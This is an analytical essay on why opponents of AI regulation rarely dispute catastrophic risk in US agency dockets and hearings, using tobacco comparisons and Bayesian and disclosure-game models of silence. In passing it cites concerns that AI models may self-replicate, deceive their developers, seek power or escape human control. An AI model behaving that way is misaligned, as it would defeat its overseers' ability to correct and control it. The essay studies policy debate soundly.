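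5. **Hand-coded set.** Two people code every selected document without seeing each other's labels or a model's. In the food stamp study, the human annotator changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing what the models had written, so the order matters. Ideally one coder is worried about AI catastrophe and the other thinks the worry is overblown. They practise on 200 passages that include plenty of likely disputes, rewrite any rule that caused trouble, and test themselves on 200 new ones. A third person settles the disagreements that remain.

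6. **Model check.** Fix the model version and the prompt before starting, and ask about one label and one paragraph at a time. Measure sensitivity and specificity against the hand-coded set, using at least 2,000 passages that aren't disputes. For organisations, the model's main job is to find disputes that both people overlooked, and a person should confirm each one.

7. **Published codebook.** Release the category definitions, the borderline rules, the prompt, and every coded passage with both coders' original labels. Report the main share alongside the mention rate, by organisation and by coalition, and give separate totals that count evidence objections and bare denials as disputes. A reader who thinks that "speculative" usually means "false" can then recalculate the share without coding the dockets again.

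## Why commenters who oppose regulation may leave the risk undisputed

Even a perfect count of the disputes wouldn't explain why so many opponents of AI rules never discuss catastrophe. A lobbyist who spends ten pages on compliance costs may privately fear a catastrophe, find the idea silly, or never have thought about it. Five explanations are plausible, and each leads to a different prediction.

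| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were true |
|---|---|
| They accept the risk | They affirm it when asked and suggest other ways to reduce it |
| They think it too implausible to answer | They dismiss it in passing and argue against it properly only when pressed |
| Other arguments are cheaper and work better on officials | They adapt their arguments to the official, and lead with cost even where a denial would help |
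| A denial would contradict their own public statements | Companies that have warned of catastrophe stay quiet, while organisations that haven't deny it |
| Nobody asked | The same organisation discusses the risk when an agency raises it and drops it when the agency doesn't |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, even of a single commenter. Telling them apart requires cases where they predict different things, and a 2024 Commerce Department proposal provides some.

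### The 2024 reporting rule

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. It would have required companies to notify the agency every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too. BIS would then have asked for details, including the results of any tests of whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help someone make biological weapons.

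The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had to answer significant comments on its proposed rule, so opponents had a reason to file every serious objection. Denying the danger would have been relevant, since BIS partly justified the rule by the possibility that adversaries would use the AI models it covered to develop weapons. Opponents could also challenge BIS's claim of legal authority under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. That section lets the president collect information needed to administer the Act.

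BIS welcomed comments on every aspect of the rule but didn't ask whether the models were dangerous. It said it was particularly interested in how often companies should report, how the agency should collect and store the data, and where to set the thresholds.

The trade associations wrote mainly about those topics. BIS had estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) calculated that this came to about 333 hours per company and said the real burden would be higher. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) did the same. All three asked for less frequent reports and raised the question of exempting them from the Freedom of Information Act. The letters are similar enough that the associations may have shared talking points, in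 which case an analyst counting by coalition would count them as one.

Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, asked what a programmer who contributes to an open source AI project in their spare time would have to report, when they may not know who started the project or what its plans are. The Center for Data Innovation raised the same difficulty in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024).

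None of these five organisations challenged BIS's authority. SIIA even described the agency's expertise in national security as an important reason for giving it the job. The only jurisdiction argument came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group that wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. That makes one in six, compared with none among the seventeen NTIA commenters coded earlier, so jurisdiction arguments rose slightly at most, and neither group is a random sample. All six made a cost argument and none directly disputed the risk. (For the Foundation, this coding rests on its press release.)

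Bullock (2024) reviewed the public comments for the Institute for Law & AI in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* and found that none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting in principle, though they would have had to file the reports. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer questions. OpenAI went further and asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security.

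The companies may have accepted the risk, or they may have found the rule too mild to fight. BIS estimated that the reports would take each company about eight weeks of one employee's time a year. Even five times that would be less than one full-time job. Bullock points out that the leading companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Commenters have far more reason to dispute the danger when they oppose a ban than when they oppose a reporting requirement, so this docket is a weak test of whether rulemaking leads them to deny the risk. BIS also accepted confidential versions of comments, so a company could have made a fuller case about its models in a version the public can't read.

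#### When the legal argument makes a denial unnecessary

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that BIS was misusing emergency powers because AI "does not constitute an emergency". This doesn't directly dispute the risk, since someone could say that AI is no emergency today and still think it may well kill millions of people in ten years.

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center policy brief published outside the docket, Mehra (2025) made the legal argument that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure tangible goods in a crisis. Mehra argued that President Biden had stretched the Act to cover AI, which Biden treated partly as "a speculative future threat". If the Act doesn't cover crises that have yet to emerge, an opponent can win by pointing out that the catastrophe hasn't happened, and doesn't need to argue that it won't.

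Bullock thought the legal objection was weak. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used it for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule three months after comments closed.

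### The same organisations, asked a different question

At least four of the organisations that wrote to BIS in October 2024 had also written to NTIA in March, when NTIA asked directly about the risks of open models. Comparing each organisation's two letters is the closest thing in these dockets to an experiment on the "nobody asked" explanation. Mozilla repeated some of its March arguments in October, including its warning against export controls on open source AI. The other three organisations are more useful for this comparison because they changed what they said about risk.

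In March the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged NTIA to rely on "sound science and not unsubstantiated concerns" about open models, and to focus on marginal risk. In its October letter, the Chamber discussed staff time, logistics and confidentiality, but not whether the models were dangerous.

SIIA's comments changed more. Its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) drew on a research paper to say that some risks, such as those to cybersecurity, were "more speculative than proven". It added that the risk of someone using an open model to find information for a biological attack appeared no greater than with an ordinary internet search. That argument compares AI with a world without AI, so a coder could fairly record it as a direct dispute, though only about one kind of misuse. (SIIA did accept that open models posed considerable marginal risk for fake intimate images.) By October,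 SIIA had dropped the whole discussion of how real the risks were.

The Center for Data Innovation objected to computing thresholds both times, for different reasons. In March, Castro cited uncertainty about risk and told NTIA that no evidence justified special treatment for models above a threshold. In October, the Center told BIS that thresholds were a poor measure because some models trained with less computing power "could present far greater risks". Both points can be true, but the Center seems to have started with its objection to thresholds and chosen the point about risk to fit.

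When an agency asked about risk, these three organisations offered objections about the evidence, marginal-risk arguments and one narrow dispute. When an agency didn't ask, they mostly left these out. This decently supports the idea that many commenters are silent on risk because nobody asked them about it. But three organisations is a very small sample, and the two consultations differed in more than whether they asked about risk. NTIA was considering whether to restrict the publication of models, while BIS only wanted information about them.

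Commenters can raise AI risk even when a notice doesn't ask about it. On the page about its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, the Center for AI Policy warned that models' "tendencies towards deception and power seeking" become more worrying as AI agents act more independently, though BIS hadn't listed that among its three topics. An opponent of regulation with a good rebuttal could have volunteered it in the same way.

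Commenters who oppose regulation may leave the risk undisputed partly because they lack time. The Chamber complained to NTIA that the agency had refused a 60-day extension, and said businesses could therefore provide only "limited feedback". A trade association can ask its members about paperwork within a month, as the Chamber did for BIS. It would struggle to write a careful reply in that time to the argument that advanced AI might deceive its developers, and few of its members would have any expertise to offer.

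Commenters also adapt to whoever is in office. In October 2025, NetChoice (2025), a trade association, answered OSTP's request about regulatory reform by quoting the administration's aim of "AI dominance" and applauding its Action Plan. It called the European Union's AI Act "stifling" and "paranoid". "Paranoid" suggests that the fears behind the Act are groundless, but NetChoice gives no argument for this. It may think the risk too silly to answer, or it may just be writing what it knows the White House likes to read. In the same docket, TechNet said the government should consider AI-specific rules only where "genuine gaps exist" in current law, which commits it to no view about catastrophe.

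### How interest groups choose their arguments

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider proposed in 1960 that groups defending the status quo would rather argue about principle and procedure than about facts. *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions* (Apollonio, Lopipero and Bero, 2007) explains that nobody can prove or disprove that the government has no right to regulate smoking, whereas a new study may refute an industry's claim that second-hand smoke is harmless. Arguments about jurisdiction over AI have the same advantage, because no accident or test result will show that a company was wrong to say that Congress rather than California should regulate frontier models.

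Apollonio and colleagues tested Schattschneider's ideas on six US states that debated restrictions on workplace smoking. They coded the testimony sentence by sentence and scored each law by how well it protected people from smoke. States where more outsiders testified tended to pass stronger laws, but the researchers found no clear relationship between ideological arguments and the outcome. So even if groups prefer arguments that nobody can disprove, those arguments may not be the ones that win.

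Apollonio and Bero (2009), in *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, studied the same states and counted 2,752 arguments of all types. They labelled the arguments as scientific, economic, ideological or procedural, and a sentence could have more than one label. The opponents did dispute the danger, calling studies of second-hand smoke "fundamentally flawed" and "scientifically unsound". They also warned of lost business and compliance costs.

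The states varied enormously in how much they debated the science of second-hand smoke. In Utah, which passed the strongest law, 67 outsiders took part, and most of the debate was about health and research. In Louisiana, only three outsiders took part, and hardly anyone mentioned the health effects. A lobbyist from the Tobacco Institute sat in committee hearings there and dictated amendments to senators line by line. The resulting law required businesses to do little more than post a smoking policy.

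Across the six states, the share of arguments about science, whether they appealed to it or attacked it, had a correlation of 0.92 with the strength of the law. Apollonio and Bero acknowledge that six cases can't show that one caused the other, and states differ in many ways. But if discussing the science helps a law's supporters even when the discussion is hostile, opponents would do better to argue about something else.

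Louisiana suggests a simpler reason for silence, which is that opponents who are already winning don't need to dispute the danger. Since January 2025, opponents of AI regulation have written to an administration that largely agrees with them, so a debate about extinction could only weaken their position.

Whether opponents of regulation dispute the risk also depends on the venue. Apollonio and Bero review earlier studies of three proposed workplace smoking regulations, two state and one federal, in which both supporters and opponents relied mainly on economic and ideological claims. Opponents of smoking restrictions therefore attacked the science before legislators but argued mostly about money and freedom before agencies. An AI docket full of cost arguments could come from an industry that accepts the danger or from one that would deny it in another venue.

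### What the tobacco and climate comparisons add

Tobacco companies kept relying on cost arguments long afterwards. In 2012 the British government consulted on standardised cigarette packaging. *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) examined the submissions of the four multinational tobacco companies and found that they cited 74 pieces of evidence for the two claims in its title. The evidence was of poor quality, and the companies cited no independent, peer-reviewed evidence that supported the claims.

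Ulucanlar and colleagues describe the tobacco industry's general strategy as exaggerating a policy's costs while dismissing or denying its benefits, often through third parties. A company can deny a policy's benefits without denying the danger. Plain packs, for example, could fail to stop anyone smoking even though smoking kills. *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation* reports that alcohol companies in Australia argued similarly, saying that current regulation was satisfactory and that there was insufficient evidence that marketing contributes to drinking.

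Consultation procedures can themselves favour such arguments. British American Tobacco and other corporations pressed for reforms that were supposed to make European policymaking more transparent and evidence-based, expecting the new procedures to make health policies harder to pass (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014, *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*).

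The tobacco industry also found a way to dismiss a danger without calling it small. According to *The Science for Profit Model*, it promoted a rule that governments should ignore any study in which exposure did not at least double the risk of disease. Second-hand smoke multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 1.2 and of heart disease by about 1.3, so the rule would have excluded even a flawless study of either. This is a good reason to ask anyone who objects that the evidence of AI risk is too weak what evidence would satisfy them. If only an actual catastrophe would, the objection has the same effect as denying the risk, whatever the person believes.

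The analogy with the tobacco industry is weakest here because epidemiologists had measured the harm from second-hand smoke, so the industry was setting its standard of proof just above a known figure. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI catastrophe, and a person who asks for better evidence may simply want it.

The AI industry is also more divided than the tobacco industry was. In the six states Apollonio and Bero studied, all seven tobacco representatives opposed the smoking laws, as did 49 of the 59 other business representatives who took a position. By contrast, some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people who sell it. Anthropic told the White House that its own model was getting better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and the tobacco submissions contain no obvious equivalent.

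In the congressional speeches that Coan and colleagues studied, opponents of climate policy added arguments about cost while continuing to attack the science. By analogy, many cost arguments against AI regulation wouldn't mean that opponents had stopped denying the risk.

But AI sceptics are disputing a forecast, whereas climate contrarians were disputing a warming trend that scientists could measure year after year. The AI record also covers only about three years, starting with NTIA's 2023 inquiry, which did little to invite comments on the risk. That is too short to tell whether opponents are moving from denying the risk to objecting to the cost of regulation, as people often assume climate contrarians did, or whether most of them objected to the cost from the start.

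### Warning of catastrophe while opposing the rules

Critics accuse AI companies of warning about catastrophe in public and then lobbying against rules that might prevent it. The Future of Life Institute compiled the companies' positions on legislation up to late 2025, and OpenAI's record looks the worst in this respect. In 2023 it lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, saying that requirements such as outside evaluations would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. It later told California's governor that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

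Google DeepMind and Meta also opposed SB 1047. The Institute campaigns on AI risk and has an incentive to highlight such opposition, but the reasons it lists for the companies' positions are almost all about burdens, innovation or who should regulate. It doesn't report any company saying that the danger was too small to act on.

The companies reply that someone can accept a risk and still oppose a particular rule. The two positions are plainly compatible, since a person who fears house fires can object to a badly written building code, and companies do sometimes hold both. Anthropic raised concerns about SB 1047, helped to reshape it, and then cautiously supported it when the company's chief executive concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a later California bill that requires transparency from frontier developers. It would have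 preferred a federal law but said that AI was developing too quickly for California to wait.

The reply is more convincing when a company names a rule it would accept and then supports that rule once someone proposes it. OpenAI's record is mixed. It accepted the principle of mandatory reporting to BIS, under which companies that failed to comply could have faced civil and criminal penalties. But Altman proposed licences for the most capable models in 2023, and two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Like Anthropic, OpenAI preferred federal law to state law, but it supported blocking state laws before Congress had passed a federal one. Until Congress passes one, that position leaves developers with fewer binding rules, however sincerely OpenAI wants a federal law.

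A company might believe its own warnings and still oppose a rule because it expects a less careful competitor to benefit. So even if the charge is fair, that doesn't mean the companies secretly think the danger is small.

AI companies' public warnings make it awkward for them to deny the risk. Denial has been more awkward since the autumn of 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown and OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer testified in New York that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable.

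This can't be the whole explanation, because organisations that were freer to deny the risk mostly didn't deny it either. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun argued publicly that defences would keep up with dangerous AI, but the passages that others quote from Meta's 2025 filing are about China and conflicting state laws. The Chamber, SIIA and CCIA had no chief executive's warning to contradict, and they wrote to BIS about reporting schedules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act, another bill on frontier models, partly through CCIA. An association that speaks for several companies may avoid the subject of extinction because its members disagree about it, and write about paperwork because they can agree on that.

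Nvidia comes closest to what the contradiction explanation predicts. It sells chips rather than frontier models, and its chief scientist and chief executive have both publicly dismissed the danger.

Dwyer's answer also makes the companies' reply harder to defend. If a company wants developers to make an extremely strong case for human control before they train a model, it can still object to the details of a bill. But it has to explain who should judge whether the case is strong enough, and what should happen to a developer that trains the model anyway.

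## What missing rebuttals are evidence for

Some readers treat the missing rebuttals as evidence that the argument for AI danger is sound. They reason that companies facing regulation had the money and the motive to look for a serious flaw in it, and would have told the government if they had found one. This inference holds only if the companies were more likely to stay silent about a sound argument than about a flawed one.

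### How far a silence should move someone

Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a number. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use its odds form, which for a missing rebuttal is:

odds after the silence = odds before × (probability of silence if the argument is sound / probability of silence if it is flawed)

Suppose a reader thinks a particular argument that AI is dangerous has a 20% chance of being sound, which is odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). She guesses that a trade association would leave the argument unanswered with probability 0.9 if it is sound and 0.7 if it is flawed. If the association doesn't answer it, she multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises them to about 0.32 and her estimate from 20% to about 24%. The table repeats the calculation with other invented guesses.

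| Silence if sound | Silence if flawed | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 16% |

When silence is equally likely either way, she learns nothing from it. The last row describes commenters who answer arguments they find worrying and ignore the ones they find silly. If most opponents of regulation behave like that, their silence is slight evidence against the argument.

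With the original guesses, the association would file a rebuttal with probability 0.1 if the argument is sound and 0.3 if it is flawed. Finding one would therefore lower her confidence from 20% to about 8%, a much bigger change than the four points she gained from silence. Anyone who would lose confidence on seeing a rebuttal has to gain a little on seeing none, so the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong here if taken strictly, though it's still decent practical advice when the gain is this small. Stephens (2011) examines the motto in the same framework in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*.

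(All these percentages are about one argument. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so 24% is not her probability of a catastrophe.)

### When a silence counts

*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) uses the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog does nothing on the night someone takes a racehorse from its stable. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the thief, because it would almost certainly have barked at a stranger. Before historians and philosophers draw a conclusion from a document's silence, they similarly require that its author would have known the fact, had a reason to mention it, and left a record that survives.

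A missing rebuttal is stronger evidence when the person commenting would have known of one if it existed. A trade association's policy staff may never have studied the argument that advanced AI would deceive its developers, much less found a mistake in it. Frontier developers employ people who know that argument well, so their silence should count for more. Nobody writing to OSTP in March 2025 could have answered the case that Kokotajlo built on the Hugging Face break-in of 2026. For a hearing, a committee can pick someone who ought to know, such as Nvidia's chief scientist, but companies often send policy executives, who may know less than the companies' researchers.

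Ordinary people seem to make this adjustment. Young and colleagues asked 325 British adults about a politician who ignores a question on whether the government's tax reforms have worked. The participants drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister than when he was a junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. They also drew stronger conclusions when he ignored the question in Parliament, where lying was illegal, than when he ignored a journalist in the street. (The study measured what people infer from silence, which needn't be what is true.)

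A company that stands to lose money from a rule has a reason to tell officials that the danger is small whether or not it is, so readers can't learn anything about the argument from its motive alone. In the model that Young and colleagues propose, silence is informative because the speaker is also reluctant to say something false. A biased speaker who faces a penalty for inaccuracy makes the convenient claim if they believe it and stays silent if they don't. Without the penalty, they make the claim either way.

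The penalty for lying in a docket is close to zero. Nobody cross-examines a commenter, and nobody can show that a forecast about AI was a lie when its author wrote it. So if opponents of regulation had badly wanted officials to believe the danger was small, the model predicts that they would have said so whatever they thought. Most didn't, which suggests that they had less interest in making the claim than people assume, perhaps because other arguments were easier to make or because nobody asked them. A senator's direct question gives a witness a reason to speak, and an oath makes a deliberate lie riskier, so silence at a hearing is better evidence than silence in a docket.

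It also isn't always clear whether a source would gain by denying the risk. Critics including a16z have accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger to hold back competitors. If that is even partly right, a frontier developer may leave the risk undenied simply because it wants people to believe in it. The trade associations have a clearer motive to deny the risk but less expertise than the developers. Nvidia has both a clear motive and the expertise, and its chief scientist did deny the risk.

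A second experiment by Young and colleagues shows that simple models of motive can fail. A man named Keith said nothing when someone asked whether a colleague had committed a workplace offence. When Keith was the colleague's enemy, the results didn't fit the model. Participants read more into his silence at a party than at an official inquiry, and more when he rarely saw the colleague at work. The researchers suspect that participants imagined a pressure the model left out, the trouble Keith would be in for informing on a co-worker, but no version they tried that included loyalty reproduced the results. A trade association whose members disagree about AI risk is under a similar pressure to stay silent.

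Most rebuttals made in formal comments would have left a public record, though NITRD removed some responses before posting the rest, and companies could give BIS confidential versions of theirs. Open hearings leave transcripts, but closed ones may not. A count based on transcripts would therefore record no denial from the participants who reportedly answered "zero" at Senator Schumer's closed forum.

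Critics can also publish rebuttals outside the official record. Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had barely covered it. Someone who reads only dockets could similarly conclude that an argument has no rebuttal, when critics have made one on a podcast.

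A reader might also take ten pages on compliance costs as a sign that the writer had no answer on catastrophe. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her co-authors study a similar inference from references like "James is always punctual and polite", which can leave an employer thinking worse of James than no reference would. The employer assumes that the referee would have mentioned something better if they could. The inference is weaker for comments to OSTP, because a referee knows that the employer wants to hear about ability, whereas OSTP asked commenters for policy actions. It is more reasonable for NTIA's 2024 docket, where the agency asked about risk and commenters could have answered with their best point.

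### Adding up many silences

A single letter without a rebuttal is only weak evidence that an argument for danger is sound, as multiplying the probabilities of the three conditions shows. Suppose the argument is flawed, and there is a 20% chance that a given association has spotted the flaw, a 30% chance that it would then put it in the letter, and a 90% chance that the passage survives and a coder recognises it. The chance of finding a rebuttal is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 5.4%. If the argument is sound, suppose there is a 2% chance that the association files a mistaken rebuttal. The probability of finding no rebuttal is then 98% if the argument is sound and 94.6% if it is flawed, so a reader who starts out 20% confident that the argument is sound should move to just under 21%.

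There were hundreds of organisations, though. One silence is very weak evidence, but if a hundred organisations stayed silent and each silence were independent, the reader would multiply the odds by 1.036 a hundred times and reach a probability of nearly 90%.

It would be a mistake to treat each missing rebuttal as independent evidence. *The Argument from Silence, Part 2*, a blog post about ancient writers who don't mention Jesus's empty tomb, explains that the probability of each further silence has to be calculated given the earlier ones. Once fifty associations have written only about paperwork, we should expect the fifty-first to do the same, whether or not the argument is sound.

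A common cause makes the silences much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no organisation would have filed a rebuttal in this consultation, perhaps because the agency asked about something else. Otherwise, the hundred organisations behave independently, as before. The probability of a hundred silences is now about 57% if the argument is sound and 50% if it is flawed, so the reader's probability that the argument is sound rises from 20% to 22% instead of 90%. Almost all of the earlier increase depended on assuming that the silences had no common cause, and the previous section's comparison of letters to NTIA and BIS suggests that they often had one.

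### When silence amounts to a confession

In one economic theory, silence is extremely informative. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that interested parties may reveal everything they know, including bad news, if their audience is sceptical enough. In a hypothetical example, every AI company has tested its own models and has a safety score, with the scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. A company can show its score to a regulator or hide it, but can't fake it.

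1. If the regulator assumes that a silent company is average, at 50, every company above 50 gains by showing its score.
2. The regulator then knows that the silent companies are all below 50, and assumes 25. Every company above 25 now speaks up.
3. The assumption falls to 12.5, then about 6, and so on, until only a company with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by speaking.

Economists call this unravelling. If it applied to AI policy, a company that offered no evidence of safety would be admitting that it had none. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives two conditions for the result, that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience knows the sender has information, but neither holds in the dockets.

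**Disclosure can be costly.** Test results can contain trade secrets. Suppose publishing a score costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. Companies scoring below 20 then stay silent, because a company at exactly 20 is left with 10 after the cost, which is also the average score of the silent companies. The regulator should still treat silence as a bad sign, but a weaker one than before. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains possible as long as the cost of disclosing never exceeds the value of what is disclosed.

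**The sender may have nothing to disclose.** This matters more here, because nobody outside a trade association knows whether it ever looked for a flaw in the argument. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and a sender can't prove that she lacks any. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what the audience should then believe. Adapted to the example, it is:

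estimate for a silent company = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × *F* × *m*] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *F*]

Here *p* is the share of companies that have a score, *F* is the share of scores that companies hide, and *m* is the average hidden score. When disclosure is free, companies hide any score below the estimate, and this rule determines the estimate's value.

| Share of companies with a score | What the regulator should assume about a silent one |
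|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 10% | 49 |

If only a tenth of the companies have anything to show, silence lowers the regulator's estimate by one point. Frontier developers belong near the top of the table because they test their models, while most of the organisations that wrote to NTIA and OSTP probably belong near the bottom.

The audience also has to react to small differences. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that full disclosure can fail when a policymaker has only a few options to choose from. Suppose a regulator leaves alone any company it believes scores above 40, and assumes that a company that discloses nothing scores 50. A company that scores 60 then gains nothing by proving it. Opponents of AI rules have been in roughly that position since January 2025.

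Real audiences are also less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the missing information unless they got repeated feedback, and the senders predicted this fairly accurately. An official reading ten thousand responses is unlikely to notice that one lacks a section on loss of control.

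Opponents may not make up for each other's omissions. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition among interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is generally not enough otherwise, though it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Kartik and colleagues add that when disclosure is costly, inviting another witness can make the existing one reveal less, even if the two are on opposite sides. A witness who thinks the committee is reading too much into his silence expects the other witness's evidence to correct the committee's view on average, so he has less reason to pay to disclose his own. If withholding information costs money instead, the effect reverses and each witness leads the other to reveal more. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which US regulators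 fined $70 million in 2015 for not reporting deaths and injuries, but there is no such fine for leaving a subject out of an RFI response.

The most important difference between the models and the dockets, for judging an argument rather than a company, is that the models are about private facts. In the models, only the company knows its test scores, so the regulator has to draw inferences from its silence. Anyone who wants to know whether a published argument works can examine it for flaws directly.

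### People who would have spoken anyway

The same caution applies to people who did speak. The Center for AI Policy existed to press for rules on dangerous AI and would have warned the government about catastrophe on almost any evidence. The Alliance for the Future was about as certain to file a dismissal. If it would have dismissed a sound argument for danger with probability 0.95 and a flawed one with probability 0.98, a reader who thought the argument 20% likely to be sound would lower that to 19.5% after learning of the dismissal.

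Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic before telling the New York City Council that humanity would probably lose control of AI. People rarely give up a job like that to say something they don't believe, but his sincerity doesn't show that he is right. Researchers who looked at the same systems and weren't alarmed had no reason to resign and ask to testify, so testimony from former employees doesn't show how common their views are among insiders.

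Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against what the speaker wants. The Center for AI Policy's remark that most AI systems are relatively benign is better evidence for that claim than the same remark from NetChoice would be. Anthropic's admission about its own model and biological weapons deserves some extra weight for the same reason.

The points above concern only the fact that someone filed a dispute or a warning. If they also gave a reason, as Dally did, the reader can check it, and their motives matter much less. A reader who finds a rebuttal should work out which premise it attacks and whether the attack succeeds. A successful rebuttal outweighs any number of people failing to object, even if a lobbyist wrote it, while a failed one shows only that this critic's answer was bad.

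### A question evaded under oath

Young and colleagues suggest treating evasions such as "No comment" or "I don't know" much like silence, unless the speaker has a genuine reason for not answering, such as a court case. An evasion is usually more informative than a gap in a written comment because someone asked the speaker about the issue, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to.

Suppose a senator asks a company's witness for the probability of catastrophe, and the witness gives no number. The company might have a low estimate that it trusts, a high estimate, or no estimate. The figures below are again invented.

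| What the company has | Before the question | Chance of giving no number | After the evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low estimate it trusts | 30% | 0.2 | 8% |
| A high estimate | 10% | 0.95 | 13% |
| No estimate | 60% | 0.95 | 79% |

Shane Cahill of Meta told the New York City Council that he didn't have a precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. This evasion is mostly evidence that Meta has no reassuring number it could defend, since a company facing new rules would normally want to share one. It barely raises the chance that Meta is hiding a frightening number. A request for a written reply could settle whether Meta has a framework that Cahill didn't have with him.

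An oath adds less than one might expect to testimony about the future. It deters a witness who believes a risk is 10% from saying it is zero, but "I don't know" is nearly always a safe answer, and often a true one. The senator's phrasing also matters. When Altman answered about jobs in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal had just suggested jobs as the topic, so the answer is poor evidence that Altman was hiding a fear of extinction.

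A refusal to appear is even harder to interpret. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing in June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had claimed there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China. "He will not show up here to repeat those claims under oath," she said (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She plainly wanted her audience to conclude that he doubted his own claims. He might have, but a lawyer could well have told him to avoid sworn questions on the subject even if everything he had said was true, because federal prosecutors were alleging that people had diverted billions of dollars' worth of chips and servers. To judge her inference, we would want to know how often Huang turns down hearings on subjects where he has nothing to fear. The hearing wasn't about whether AI could kill everyone, so his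 absence isn't evidence of whether he would repeat under oath that such worries are "made up".
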